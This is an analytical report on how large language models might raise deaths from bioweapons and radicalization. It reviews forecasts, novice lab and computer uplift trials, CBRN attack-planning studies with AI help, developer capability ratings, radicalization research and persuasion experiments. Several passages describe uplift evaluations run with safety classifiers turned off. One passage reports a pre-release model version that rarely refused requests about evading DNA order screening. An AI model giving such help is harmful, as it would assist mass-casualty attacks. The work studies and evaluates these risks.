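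### What forecasters expect

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. (LLMs are large language models, the technology behind chatbots.) The institute asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters for the yearly probability, as of 2028, of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The specialists' median estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% when they assumed that AI had gained several capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

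The estimate with safeguards is for a slightly different scenario, in which AI enables half of non-experts to make an influenza virus. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that the median specialist put the risk in that scenario at 1.25%, or 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against jailbreaks and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders.

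| Scenario | Median specialist's yearly probability |
|---|---|
| No added AI capability | 0.3% |
| Several AI capabilities, including matching top virologists on a test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza | 1.25% |
| The same, with both safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards remove almost 90% of the increase from 0.3% to 1.25%. This matters for any comparison with radicalization, because even at the minimum toll, each tenth of a percentage point means 100 expected deaths a year. Estimates of harm that use the 1.5% figure apply to models without these safeguards. AI developers control only one of the two measures, and the forecast does not show how much that measure would achieve if DNA sellers did not check their orders.

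The specialists included faculty from leading molecular biology laboratories and researchers from biosecurity think tanks, and 27 of the 46 reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. They know a lot about what can go wrong, but some may have chosen the field because they were already worried about the risks.

The institute later had a rare chance to check forecasts of this kind against a result. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the outcome of a trial in which novices attempted laboratory work with or without AI. The median prediction was that 12% would succeed without AI and 27% with it. The actual rates were 6.6% and 5.2%. Virologists were the least accurate, with median predictions of 30% and 40%. Superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions but no special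 training in biology, came closest with 8% and 16%, though they too expected AI to help much more than it did.

The same people had also estimated the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. The middle half of their answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference. Of the 65 who answered again after learning the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 kept them and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

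These forecasts are best used as rough orders of magnitude. A decade without such an epidemic would do little to show whether the yearly probability is 0.3% or 1.5%, because it would occur 97% of the time at the lower rate and 86% of the time at the higher one. "Human-caused" is also broader than terrorism. The second survey explicitly included laboratory accidents, so part of the baseline may have nothing to do with misuse.

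Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to estimate the risk of a catastrophe if a future trial found that 25% of novices succeeded in the laboratory with AI and 5% without it. The median estimate rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. Forecasters thus associated a fivefold uplift in the laboratory with roughly double the risk, presumably because a plotter has to do much besides laboratory work.

### Novices in a laboratory

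The trial that surprised the forecasters is the best evidence so far on whether chatbots help beginners do practical biology. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people in the Boston area with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory.

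The study randomly assigned 76 people to a group that could use the internet but not AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off. Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks or told them which materials to choose. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

The five tasks resembled the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence but used harmless materials. The main measure was how many participants completed all three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus that does not cause disease. In the other two tasks, participants learned to measure small volumes of liquid and the amount of RNA in a sample.

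| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) |
| Measuring liquids | 77.6% | 81.8% | 4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) |
| Growing cells (core) | 55.3% | 68.8% | 13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18.4% | 15.6% | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) |
| Producing a virus (core) | 11.8% | 18.2% | 6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) |
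| Measuring RNA | 6.6% | 10.4% | 3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) |

None of these differences is statistically significant. On the main measure, four people with AI finished, compared with five without it (risk ratio 0.79, 95% interval 0.24 to 2.62). If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have done better than the other.

The trial could easily have missed a real effect, so its finding of "no significant difference" does not mean that the models were useless. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 19% of people would succeed without AI and 40% with it. At the success rate they found, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

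Other measures suggest that the AI models helped somewhat. Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of these, more of the AI group than of the control group reached the step. The AI group also successfully grew cells about six days sooner. A statistical model that pools all five tasks estimates that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less confidence than a planned one. Still, the interval's upper limit suggests that a very large effect from these models is unlikely.

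The participants' views also suggest a modest benefit. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single chatbot. Over the weeks, people who had AI became less convinced that it was useful, while people without it increasingly believed that it would have helped them.

### Novices at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) studied similar questions using computer-based tasks and found a much larger effect. Novices worked on eight sets of biology problems relevant to biosecurity. Ten people without science backgrounds answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between using AI and using only the internet. Another 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, mostly did one long task each, with or without AI. The longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

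In a study by Zhang and colleagues, people without AI answered about 5% of questions correctly and people with AI just over 17%, or roughly 3.4 times the accuracy. The paper reports that people with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio, which compares right answers per wrong answer in the two groups. The gain is large, but people with AI still got most answers wrong.

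On a virology troubleshooting test, novices with AI scored 28%, compared with 5% for novices without it and 22% for experts who had only the internet. Novices with AI outscored the experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the novices' extra time may also have helped them. The written test results also come from only ten people.

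The models often did better alone than novices did with their help. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49%, experts 33% and novices with AI 25%. Many participants evidently ignored good answers or asked the wrong questions. The study could therefore underestimate the danger, since a plotter can learn to trust the model more.

One exception was a long virology task, on which participants with AI scored 53% and those without it scored 58%. The organizers had given everyone the key scientific paper, so nobody needed a model to find it. Some of the uplift on other tasks may therefore have come from participants using AI to find the right information quickly. However, a section was accidentally left out of this task's instructions, which makes the result less reliable.

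Zhang and colleagues also conclude that safeguards hardly hindered anyone, because 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign of having trouble with them. That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports, since participants may have met refusals without mentioning them, and some of the questions may not have been dangerous enough to trigger any.

### Why the two studies differ

The age of the models explains little of the gap, because participants in both studies used systems from about the same period, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Age matters more for how well either result applies now. These models were current in mid-2025, and developers have since released several generations of more capable ones.

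A better explanation is that the studies measured different things. In a test taken at a computer, the participant only has to recognize a correct answer from the model and copy it down. In the laboratory, a participant with the correct answer still has to keep cells alive for weeks, avoid contamination and work out why a sample failed.

Test questions are also easier for a model to answer than a beginner's questions, because experts write them in precise technical language and include the relevant facts. A novice looking at a cloudy flask may not know which facts to include. In the laboratory trial, 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image, although the models could have examined a photograph of the problem.

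But a lack of hands-on skill explains only part of the pattern. The AI group had its largest advantage in growing cells, which depends on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether the cells are healthy. It had no advantage in assembling DNA, where much of the difficulty lay in choosing the right sequences and chemicals. If a lack of hands-on skill were the only obstacle, the results should have been reversed. The models frequently gave wrong sequences, which is a failure of knowledge and reasoning. Newer models are likely to make fewer such mistakes.

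The laboratory trial is more relevant than the computer study for estimating the chance that an attack succeeds, because it measures work that an attacker would have to do. The computer study is better evidence about planning and research. It also shows how much information the models contain that novices are not yet using.

### Planning an attack on paper

There is less evidence on chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons than on biological ones. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a study from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, covered all four. Its 527 participants had no expertise in the weapons but had some basic scientific education, except in the nuclear part, which required no background.

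Each participant wrote a plan for an attack in a scenario that specified the weapon and the target. Some used only a search engine, some had an unreleased model from the start, and others wrote a plan without the model and then used it to revise. Experts scored the plans without knowing who had used AI.

Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as "material" only if the improvement was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scoring scale, both for new plans and for revised ones. Only the uplift for radiological weapons met this standard. Biological weapons showed the least uplift of the four weapon types.

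The experts rated the model's instruction expert-level in 69% of the chemical plans they sampled, 68% of the radiological, 26% of the nuclear and 19% of the biological. Expert-level instruction did not reliably produce a better plan. For example, the model often gave it for chemical weapons, where the study found no material uplift. A developer that checked only the quality of the model's answers would have flagged all four weapon types instead of one.

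The lowest of the expert panels' average ratings put the chance of mass casualties at 21% for radiological plans, 11% for chemical plans and 2.6% for biological plans. The experts were judging written plans that nobody tried to carry out. Their ratings assume that the attacker acts on the plan, so they are not estimates of the probability of an attack.

The weapons for which Gupta and colleagues found uplift were radiological, and OpenAI dropped these from its release thresholds in 2025. The omission may be reasonable, because a radiological device would usually cause far fewer deaths than an epidemic. So a model does not necessarily help most with the weapons that matter most to the estimate of harm. After Amazon added safety training and updated its content filter, the model no longer crossed the threshold in a second round of tests.

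Like other uplift studies, this one assigned participants their motive. Those in the chemical, biological and radiological parts played a lone man from the "incel" movement, whose members blame women for their lack of sexual relationships. Each received about a page describing the character's life and how he became radicalized.

### Developers' judgments

OpenAI rated its newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, both released on November 17, 2026, as High for biological and chemical capability, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). High is OpenAI's lower threshold for these weapons and concerns help for novices. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a separate set of tests for the higher threshold, Critical.

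SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, tested Astra before its release. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes the model as highly capable in biology but finds no distinct jump over earlier ones. The most important finding was that an early version, with the external classifiers off, rarely refused requests about evading DNA order screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused all of them. Versions with the full set of safeguards had refused throughout. The episode is a good argument for outside testing because it led to a fix before the public could use the model.

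Anthropic's judgment is more ambiguous. The company has one threshold for known chemical and biological weapons and another for novel ones. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reports Anthropic's view that its Opus 4.7 model and many others already provide "significant help" if the wording of the upper threshold is taken "at face value". Anthropic does not appear to read the wording that way, and treats it as a poor proxy for the actual risk. Its current policy also no longer specifies in advance which test results would mean that a model had crossed a threshold. This makes it easier for the company to respond to new evidence, but harder for outsiders to check its decisions.

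A model can be rated High even though the best laboratory trial found no significant uplift, partly because the trial used much older models. The standard of proof also differs. Companies used to rule out danger by showing that their models scored worse than experts on biology tests, according to reflections by one of the trial's researchers published by METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 was outscoring 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialties, so the tests could no longer provide that reassurance. A High rating may therefore mean that a developer cannot show the model is safe without safeguards, rather than that anyone has seen a novice succeed.

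Better evidence is slow to obtain. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and companies released four new frontier models while it ran. METR suggests running such trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests that accompany each release. That would work only if a developer can tighten safeguards afterward, and nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

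Small trials can mislead. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one in which novices planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus with help from either Beam, a new model, or Kimi K3, an existing one. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant, and one participant's result was far out of line with the others. The report concludes that neither model offers material uplift, but the trial does not show this, because it only compared the models with each other and both could be useful to a plotter. With so few participants, it could also easily have missed a difference between them.

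### The tacit-knowledge objection

The main objection to the whole estimate is that biology depends on tacit knowledge, skill that people learn through practice and cannot easily put into words. For example, a beginner may read in a protocol that cells need gentle handling, but can learn how gentle only through experience. On this view, a novice could get every published method from a chatbot and still be unable to make anything. Aum's failures with biological weapons are consistent with this objection, as is the low success rate in the laboratory trial.

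*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, finds mixed evidence for uplift in laboratory work and cites an analysis arguing that people overstate the barriers to such work. The trial by Hong and colleagues gives that argument some support. They had expected growing cells to be difficult because scientists traditionally learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the 76 novices who had only the internet managed it. Five of them completed all three core tasks with at most 156 hours in the laboratory and no AI or teacher. A committed plotter could practice for much longer than that.

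However, those five had advantages that a plotter would lack. The organizers provided a working laboratory and the necessary materials, simplified some of the tasks, and did not ask anyone to combine the steps into one project, and nobody had to hide from the police. The trial shows that tacit knowledge is a weaker barrier than some biologists thought, but it did not test several other barriers.

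Automation could weaken the barrier further by removing the need for people to do the laboratory work by hand. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes a test of how much of a simulated laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra can complete on its own, using harmless stand-in organisms. A simulation does not reproduce spills, contamination or broken equipment, so success in one would be only an early warning. According to the review, software that lets a model plan, use tools and act on the results can make it considerably more capable.

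The objection is also weak when applied to people who already have laboratory skills. A trained biologist already knows how to handle cells, and might benefit more from a chatbot's help with an unfamiliar problem. METR notes that trials with experts would be much harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and success in new research is difficult to define. Almost all of the trial evidence therefore concerns novices, although the largest harms may depend on a small number of skilled people.

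## Estimating how often radicalization ends in violence

Motive, rather than skill, limits attacks with guns, knives and vehicles, so their death toll depends mainly on how many people want to kill (N in the formula for expected deaths) and how many of them act (a). Researchers can use surveys to count people who approve of violence and databases to count attacks, but most people who approve never attack anyone. Any estimate of the harm from radicalization depends on what share of them do and what leads them to do it.

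### Two pyramids

In *Understanding Political Radicalization*, the psychologists McCauley and Moskalenko (2017) describe the gap between radical opinion and radical action with two pyramids. One sorts people by what they think about a cause, and the other by what they do for it. Both narrow toward the top because fewer people reach each higher level.

| Level | Opinion | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Top | Feel a personal moral duty to use violence | Terrorists, who break the law to attack civilians |
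| Third | Think violence for the cause is justified | Radicals, who break the law for the cause |
| Second | Believe in the cause but do not justify violence | Activists, who campaign legally |
| Base | Do not care about the cause | Do nothing for it |

People can skip levels going up or down, and somebody high in one pyramid may be at the bottom of the other. Older theories instead describe radicalization as a staircase. In one from 2005, joining a terrorist group is the next floor up from believing that terrorism is justified. If the pyramid model is right, approval of violence could double with little change in the number of attackers, whereas on a staircase everyone who came to approve of violence would also be closer to committing it.

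McCauley and Moskalenko keep the pyramids apart because attitudes are generally a poor guide to behavior, especially extreme behavior. They cite surveys in which about 45% of college students reported suicidal thoughts but 5% had attempted suicide. In another survey, as many as 91% of students said they had thought about killing someone.

Whether radicalization leads to violence also depends on means and opportunity. For months, Humam al-Balawi did nothing more than write furious jihadist posts. Then Jordanian intelligence sent him to Pakistan, and he blew himself up at a CIA base in Afghanistan. He already held extreme views, but he had no target within reach until the trip.

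People also turn to violence without first holding radical opinions. Some follow a friend or a brother, and others want status, excitement or an escape from their problems. A chatbot could therefore push somebody toward an attack without changing his politics, for instance by telling him the attack would make him famous.

Lone attackers are the hardest case for the model, because no group draws them from opinion into action. McCauley and Moskalenko suggest two types. "Disconnected-disordered" attackers have a grievance, few social ties, mental health problems and some experience with weapons. Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, is their example. "Caring-compelled" attackers are socially normal people who feel unusually strong sympathy for victims of an injustice. Clayton Waagner, who closed abortion clinics across the United States with fake anthrax letters, decided to act while holding his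 stillborn granddaughter. McCauley and Moskalenko concede that people like Waagner challenge the model, because their strong opinions do seem to have led them to act. Worries about chatbots mostly concern the disconnected type, who may have only a chatbot for company.

### How wide the gap is

American polls about jihadist violence give a rough measure. McCauley and Moskalenko cite polls in which at least 5% of Muslims in the United States said that suicide bombing of civilians in defense of Islam was often or sometimes justified, and they project this to about 50,000 adults. In ProSocial World's *Extremist Violence Has Its Roots in Morality Not Ideology*, McCauley puts the number at about 100,000 and says the authorities consider fewer than 1,000 people security threats.

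Deaths are fewer still. The Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Terrorism Index 2026* (2026) reports that attackers affiliated with Islamic State killed 71 people in the United States between 2007 and 2025, or just under four a year. That is one death a year for every 13,000 to 27,000 people who approved of suicide bombing. If the number who approved doubled and the new supporters were as violent as the existing ones, about four more people would die each year.

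This rate is accurate only to within an order of magnitude. It leaves out jihadists with no link to Islamic State, so the true figure is higher. The polls are also old, and small percentages in surveys are unreliable because some respondents answer carelessly. If 4% of respondents picked one of four answers at random, and two of the four counted as approval, those respondents would account for 2 of the 5 percentage points of approval. There would then be fewer real supporters of violence than the polls indicate, and they would be more dangerous on average.

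Researchers often say that 99% of people with radical ideas never act on them. McCauley and Moskalenko get this figure by comparing tens of thousands of people with radical opinions to perhaps hundreds of jihadist actors, not by following a group of radicals for years. Wolfowicz, Litmanovitz and colleagues (2021), in *Cognitive and behavioral radicalization*, also write that fewer than 1% act, but they cite McCauley and Moskalenko, so this is not an independent estimate.

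The figure is also easy to misuse in a formula. It describes people who hold radical opinions, whereas N counts people who intend to kill, a much smaller group that presumably acts more often. It also has no time limit, while a is a yearly rate. If 100,000 people approved of violence, an analyst who entered that number for N and 1% for a would get 1,000 attempts a year from jihadists alone, far more than the 13 terrorist incidents of every kind that the Institute for Economics & Peace counted in the United States in 2025.

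### What distinguishes people who act

Wolfowicz and colleagues pooled 127 studies from 20 countries to find out which traits and experiences correlate with radical attitudes, violent intentions and radical acts. They report each link as a correlation, r, from −1 to 1. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in one variable that goes along with variation in the other, so an r of 0.30 corresponds to 9%.

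| Factor | Attitudes | Intentions | Acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | 0.05 | 0.06* | 0.19 |
| Being an immigrant | 0.01* | −0.22 | 0.05* |
| Being male | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.39 |
| Anger | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.20* |
| Poor integration into society | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Low self-control | 0.25 | – | 0.28 |
| Deviant or radical friends | 0.17 | – | 0.30 |
| Criminal record | 0.29 | – | 0.35 |
| Radical attitudes | – | 0.48 | 0.30 |

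*An asterisk marks a result that is not statistically significant, and a dash means that the review gives no pooled estimate.*

Radical attitudes correlate more strongly with intentions than with acts, which is consistent with the two pyramids. Being male correlates only weakly with radical attitudes but substantially with acts. Previous imprisonment has the review's largest correlation with acts, at 0.63. Depression does not correlate with radical attitudes.

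On this evidence, people who commit political violence resemble other violent criminals more than they resemble the larger number of people who share their opinions. This is mildly reassuring about chatbots, because they cannot give anyone a criminal record or violent friends. It also suggests that the users most likely to become violent may not be those with the most extreme views.

A correlation of 0.30 between attitudes and acts is compatible with the claim that 99% never act, because the studies measure different things. Many of the "acts" in the correlation are illegal or violent behavior, well short of terrorism, that young people reported in questionnaires. Other studies compare convicted terrorists with nonviolent radicals and deliberately include far more terrorists than a random sample would. These comparisons can show how the groups differ, but they can't be used to estimate what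 share of radicals will attack.

They cannot establish causes either. In 186 of the review's 206 samples, researchers measured everything at a single point in time. If radical people have radical friends, the friends may have changed them, or the radical people may have sought out like-minded friends. Wolfowicz and colleagues warn that the correlations may help to assess risk but do not show that changing a factor would change the outcome.

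Bélanger, Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *An international tournament of risk factors for radical intentions*, tried to narrow down the list. They took the 12 strongest correlates of violent intentions from the 2021 review and surveyed 10,407 people in 40 countries about all of them at once, to see which still mattered when the others were held constant. Three did so consistently:

- **Moral neutralization:** the person has reasons that excuse violence.
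- **Obsessive passion:** the cause controls the person's life.
- **Perceived discrimination:** the person believes that others treat his group unjustly.

The first two also held among 80 jihadists in Spanish prisons, while the link with perceived discrimination was weaker and less certain.

A sycophantic chatbot could plausibly strengthen all three, by supplying excuses, rewarding a fixation and agreeing that the user's group is a victim. But the new study is another one-time survey, so it does not show that strengthening them would make anybody more violent. Most respondents were ordinary supporters of a governing party or ordinary Muslims, and they were asked what they would be willing to do. Prisoners also have a reason to understate how willing they are to use violence.

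### What extremist media does to its audience

Experiments avoid the problem of telling cause from effect by randomly assigning what people see. Wolfowicz, Hasisi and Weisburd (2022), in *What are the effects of different elements of media on radicalization outcomes?*, found only four such studies, with 3,196 participants in all. They estimated that a single exposure to potentially radicalizing material raises support for violence by an average of 0.08 standard deviations (95% interval −0.03 to 0.19), though the true average effect could be zero. Among people with aggressive personalities, the estimate was slightly higher, at 0.13 (0.01 to 0.25).

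A shift of 0.08 standard deviations is small. If attitudes follow a bell curve and the most extreme 5% of people approve of violence, shifting the whole curve by that much would raise that share to 5.9%.

The same shift matters more at the far end of the curve. If only the most extreme person in 100,000 were dangerous, the shift would increase the number of dangerous people by about 40%. This calculation is a good reason not to dismiss small average effects when an audience is very large, but it is a poor basis for a forecast because it assumes that everyone shifts equally and that the most extreme opinions lead to attacks. The two-pyramid model gives strong reasons to doubt the second assumption.

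The experiments are also weak evidence about extremist propaganda. In three of the four, participants saw political messages, news stories, or clips from action films and protest coverage. Only one used real propaganda, a six-minute Islamic State video, and none resembled months of contact with a source that responds. The average also combines conflicting results, an increase of 0.19 from comparisons of group averages and a decrease of 0.10 from regression models.

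The other 49 studies in the review observed people's habits without changing them. Ordinary media use had almost no correlation with radical attitudes: 0.01 for television, 0.02 for Facebook and 0.05 for time online. Coming across radical content online had a higher correlation, at 0.24 with radical attitudes and 0.23 with radical acts. Actively seeking it out had correlations of 0.22 with attitudes and 0.28 with acts.

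Content thus seems to matter more than the medium, which is a reason to test what chatbots say to people rather than worry about how long people spend with them. But people who already support Islamic State are the most likely to watch its videos, so these figures cannot separate the videos' influence from viewers' existing interest. Wolfowicz and colleagues rate most of the studies as low quality, and only two followed the same people over time.

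### Three media that raised violence

Researchers cannot randomly expose people to calls for murder and measure the resulting violence, so economists have looked for places that got more exposure than others through accidents of geography or technology. These natural experiments are the best evidence that a medium can increase violence and not just approval of it.

The most famous study concerns RTLM, a Rwandan radio station that urged its listeners to kill the Tutsi minority during the 1994 genocide. Hills blocked the station's signal in some villages but not in others nearby. *Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) used this difference in reception to compare how many people from each village took part in the killing. It attributes about 51,000 perpetrators to the station, or roughly 10% of the overall violence.

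Much of that effect was on people who could not hear the broadcasts. Yanagizawa-Drott estimates that the station caused more militia violence by influencing neighboring villages indirectly than by directly influencing villages with reception. Killers in one village evidently recruited or encouraged people in nearby villages.

The study's main weakness is that it measures whether a village could receive the station, not whether anyone there listened. Few rural Rwandans owned a radio, and those without one may have listened at a neighbor's house or a bar. The result is also specific to its setting. According to Good Authority's *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide II*, a blog post on the research, the political scientist Scott Straus argues that the broadcasts mattered only within a wider context of violence. Yanagizawa-Drott's method cannot refute this, according to the post, because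 it estimates what the radio added while soldiers and militias were already killing people. The same broadcasts might have had very little effect in a peaceful country.

*Fanning the Flames of Hate* (Müller and Schwarz, 2020) studied attacks on refugees in Germany in the mid-2010s, a tense time there. In weeks when anti-refugee posts on Facebook were more common, attacks rose more in towns where people used social media heavily than in otherwise similar towns. Something else could have caused this pattern, such as a news story that upset the same towns, so Müller and Schwarz looked at major Facebook and internet outages, which had nothing to do with refugees. A 2019 version of the paper reports that outages "fully undo" the correlation between social media and hate crime. The effect was also weaker when other news distracted people, and posts on unrelated subjects had no such effect.

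The outages make this a much stronger study than a survey, but they were few and short. Müller and Schwarz also had to rely on activity on particular pages to estimate each town's Facebook use. The 2020 abstract no longer includes the claim that outages removed the whole effect. Most importantly for estimating deaths, the attacks ranged from vandalism and arson to assault, and very few killed anyone.

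Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) requires large social networks to remove illegal posts quickly. *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* (Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz, 2022) found that the law reduced anti-refugee hate crimes in towns with more far-right Facebook users. This is among the few pieces of evidence that limiting what people read can prevent attacks.

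*Social Media and Xenophobia* (Bursztyn, Egorov and colleagues, 2019) found that more use of VK, Russia's largest social network, led to more ethnic hate crimes, but only in cities where nationalist parties had been popular before the network existed. The effect was larger for crimes with several attackers. The study relied on chance differences in when cities adopted VK. The network's founder was a student in St. Petersburg, and his fellow students were among the first users, so cities that happened to have sent more students to his university in those years adopted it earlier.

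The Russian study's main weakness is its assumption that those student networks affected hate crime only through VK. Cities that send more students to a leading university may differ in other ways, although Bursztyn and colleagues could check for this using students who attended a few years earlier or later.

In all three studies, the media did the most damage where hostility was already strong, and they seem to have worked partly by bringing people together. Radio propaganda spread from village to village through the people who acted on it, and VK had its largest effect on group crimes. A chatbot talks to one person in private and does not introduce him to accomplices. If coordination explains much of the violence in Rwanda and Russia, applying the effect sizes found there to chatbots would overstate the risk.

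The private setting could also make a chatbot more dangerous, because nobody else hears what it says. These studies don't help settle that, because they looked at radio and social networks, which both broadcast to many people at once. Separate experiments have tested whether language models can change extreme beliefs one person at a time.

### The YouTube studies

In the late 2010s, journalists and some researchers worried that YouTube's recommendations were leading ordinary viewers from mild political videos to extremist ones. This "rabbit hole" worry is the closest precedent for the fear that a chatbot might gradually radicalize an ordinary user, because in both cases software chooses what a person sees next.

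Later studies found little sign that YouTube's recommendations lead people to extremist videos. *Subscriptions and External Links Help Drive Resentful Users to Alternative and Extremist YouTube Channels* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2023) draws on records of what 1,181 Americans watched in 2020. Most of the viewing of extremist channels came from a small group of people who already scored high on racial and gender resentment. Many of them subscribed to the channels or followed links from other sites. People who did not subscribe seldom saw recommendations for extremist videos and seldom clicked on them when they did.

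YouTube had changed its recommendations in 2019 to promote less of this material, so the earlier worry may have been right and the company may have fixed the problem before the study. The study also measured viewing rather than violence, and it was far too small to detect a rare effect. If recommendations drew one viewer in 10,000 into an extremist movement, a sample of 1,181 people would have an 89% chance of including none of them.

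The YouTube findings and the studies of violence can be reconciled. Most people in Russian cities with little nationalism did not become violent when VK arrived, and most YouTube viewers did not become extremists. Both results are evidence against mass conversion of ordinary users, but they are compatible with the German and Russian studies' finding that a medium can make a hostile minority more dangerous.

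### Deaths from terrorism now

Worldwide, terrorists killed 5,582 people in 2025, according to the Institute for Economics & Peace. This was 28% fewer than in 2024 and about half the 2015 peak. Very few of the victims lived in Western countries.

| 2025 | Attacks | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| World | 2,944 | 5,582 |
| Western countries | 53 | 57 |
| United States | 13 | 28 |

The Western death toll rose by 280% in 2025, but this is weak evidence of a trend. A shooting at a Hanukkah celebration on Bondi Beach in Sydney killed 15 people and a truck attack in New Orleans killed 14, together causing half of the year's deaths. Terrorists killed 990 people in the West between 2007 and 2025, an average of 52 a year, so 2025 was close to average. The worst year was 2016, with 194 deaths.

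These swings make it hard to detect any effect of chatbots in the totals. If chatbots caused ten extra deaths a year in the West, the increase would be too small to distinguish from ordinary year-to-year variation. Neither a flat trend nor a bad year can therefore show whether chatbots contribute to the deaths.

### Lone attackers and mass violence

Lone attackers carried out 93% of fatal terrorist attacks in the West over the past five years, according to the Institute for Economics & Peace. They were three times as likely as groups of two or more to complete an attack, presumably because a person who tells nobody is harder to catch. A chatbot could most easily contribute to attacks of this kind, since it can provide encouragement that once had to come from other people.

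The average lone attacker kills few people. The West had about one death per terrorist attack in 2025, including attacks that killed nobody. At that rate, radicalization would have to cause more than 90 additional attacks a year to add 100 deaths. That would nearly triple the number of attacks from its 2025 level, and investigators would probably notice if chatbots repeatedly appeared in the evidence.

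Age also affects the estimate. Children and teenagers accounted for 42% of terrorism investigations in Europe and North America in 2025. But between 2022 and 2025, the authorities foiled 97% of plots that involved a minor, compared with 68% of plots by adults alone, so plots involving minors succeeded about a tenth as often. If chatbots mostly draw in teenagers, an estimate based on the number of new plotters will overstate the number of new deaths, at least until the plotters get older or get better help with planning.

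However, radicalization may be getting faster, which would leave parents, teachers and the police less time to step in. The Institute for Economics & Peace reports that it took an average of 18 months in 2005 and 13 months in 2016, and that it can now happen within weeks. The first two figures are averages, while the last is only what can happen, and some people may have radicalized within weeks in 2005 as well.

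The other route to violence is through organized groups and war, which account for nearly all the deaths. Of the 158,987 people whom terrorists killed between 2007 and 2025, 98% died in countries involved in a conflict at the time. Pakistan, Burkina Faso, Nigeria, Niger and the Democratic Republic of the Congo accounted for almost 70% of terrorism deaths in 2025. These figures leave out most killing by governments and their armies. The Rwandan genocide killed at least half a million people in about 100 days, more than all the terrorism in the index. If the radio station RTLM caused a tenth of those deaths, it was responsible for at least 50,000, as many as terrorists would kill in the West in almost 1,000 years at the average rate.

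Even a tiny effect of a medium on mass violence would therefore matter more than a large effect on lone attackers. A 1% rise in worldwide deaths from terrorism would mean about 56 more deaths a year, nearly as many as all terrorist attacks in the West caused in 2025.

It is much more doubtful that a chatbot could have even that effect. RTLM could reach whole villages at once, and armed men were already there to organize the killing. Armed groups in the Sahel and Pakistan have recruiters, territory and grievances that have nothing to do with AI. In sub-Saharan Africa, 71% of recruits to violent extremist groups said human rights abuses by state security forces finally made them join.

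## Estimating how far language models change extreme beliefs

Because a chatbot talks to one person at a time, researchers can study its influence by randomly assigning people to different conversations. More than 100,000 people have taken part in such experiments since 2024. The results leave little doubt that a model told to change someone's mind often can. They are much less informative about models without such instructions, conversations that last for months, and people already close to violence.

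### What one conversation can do

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, reports the largest of these experiments. In it, 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, and rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale before and after. The persuasive conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinions almost 12 points more than in a control group. Among participants contacted again a month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

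The models persuaded people mostly with facts or claims that looked like facts. Models prompted to provide a lot of information were 27% more persuasive than models prompted only to be as persuasive as possible. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

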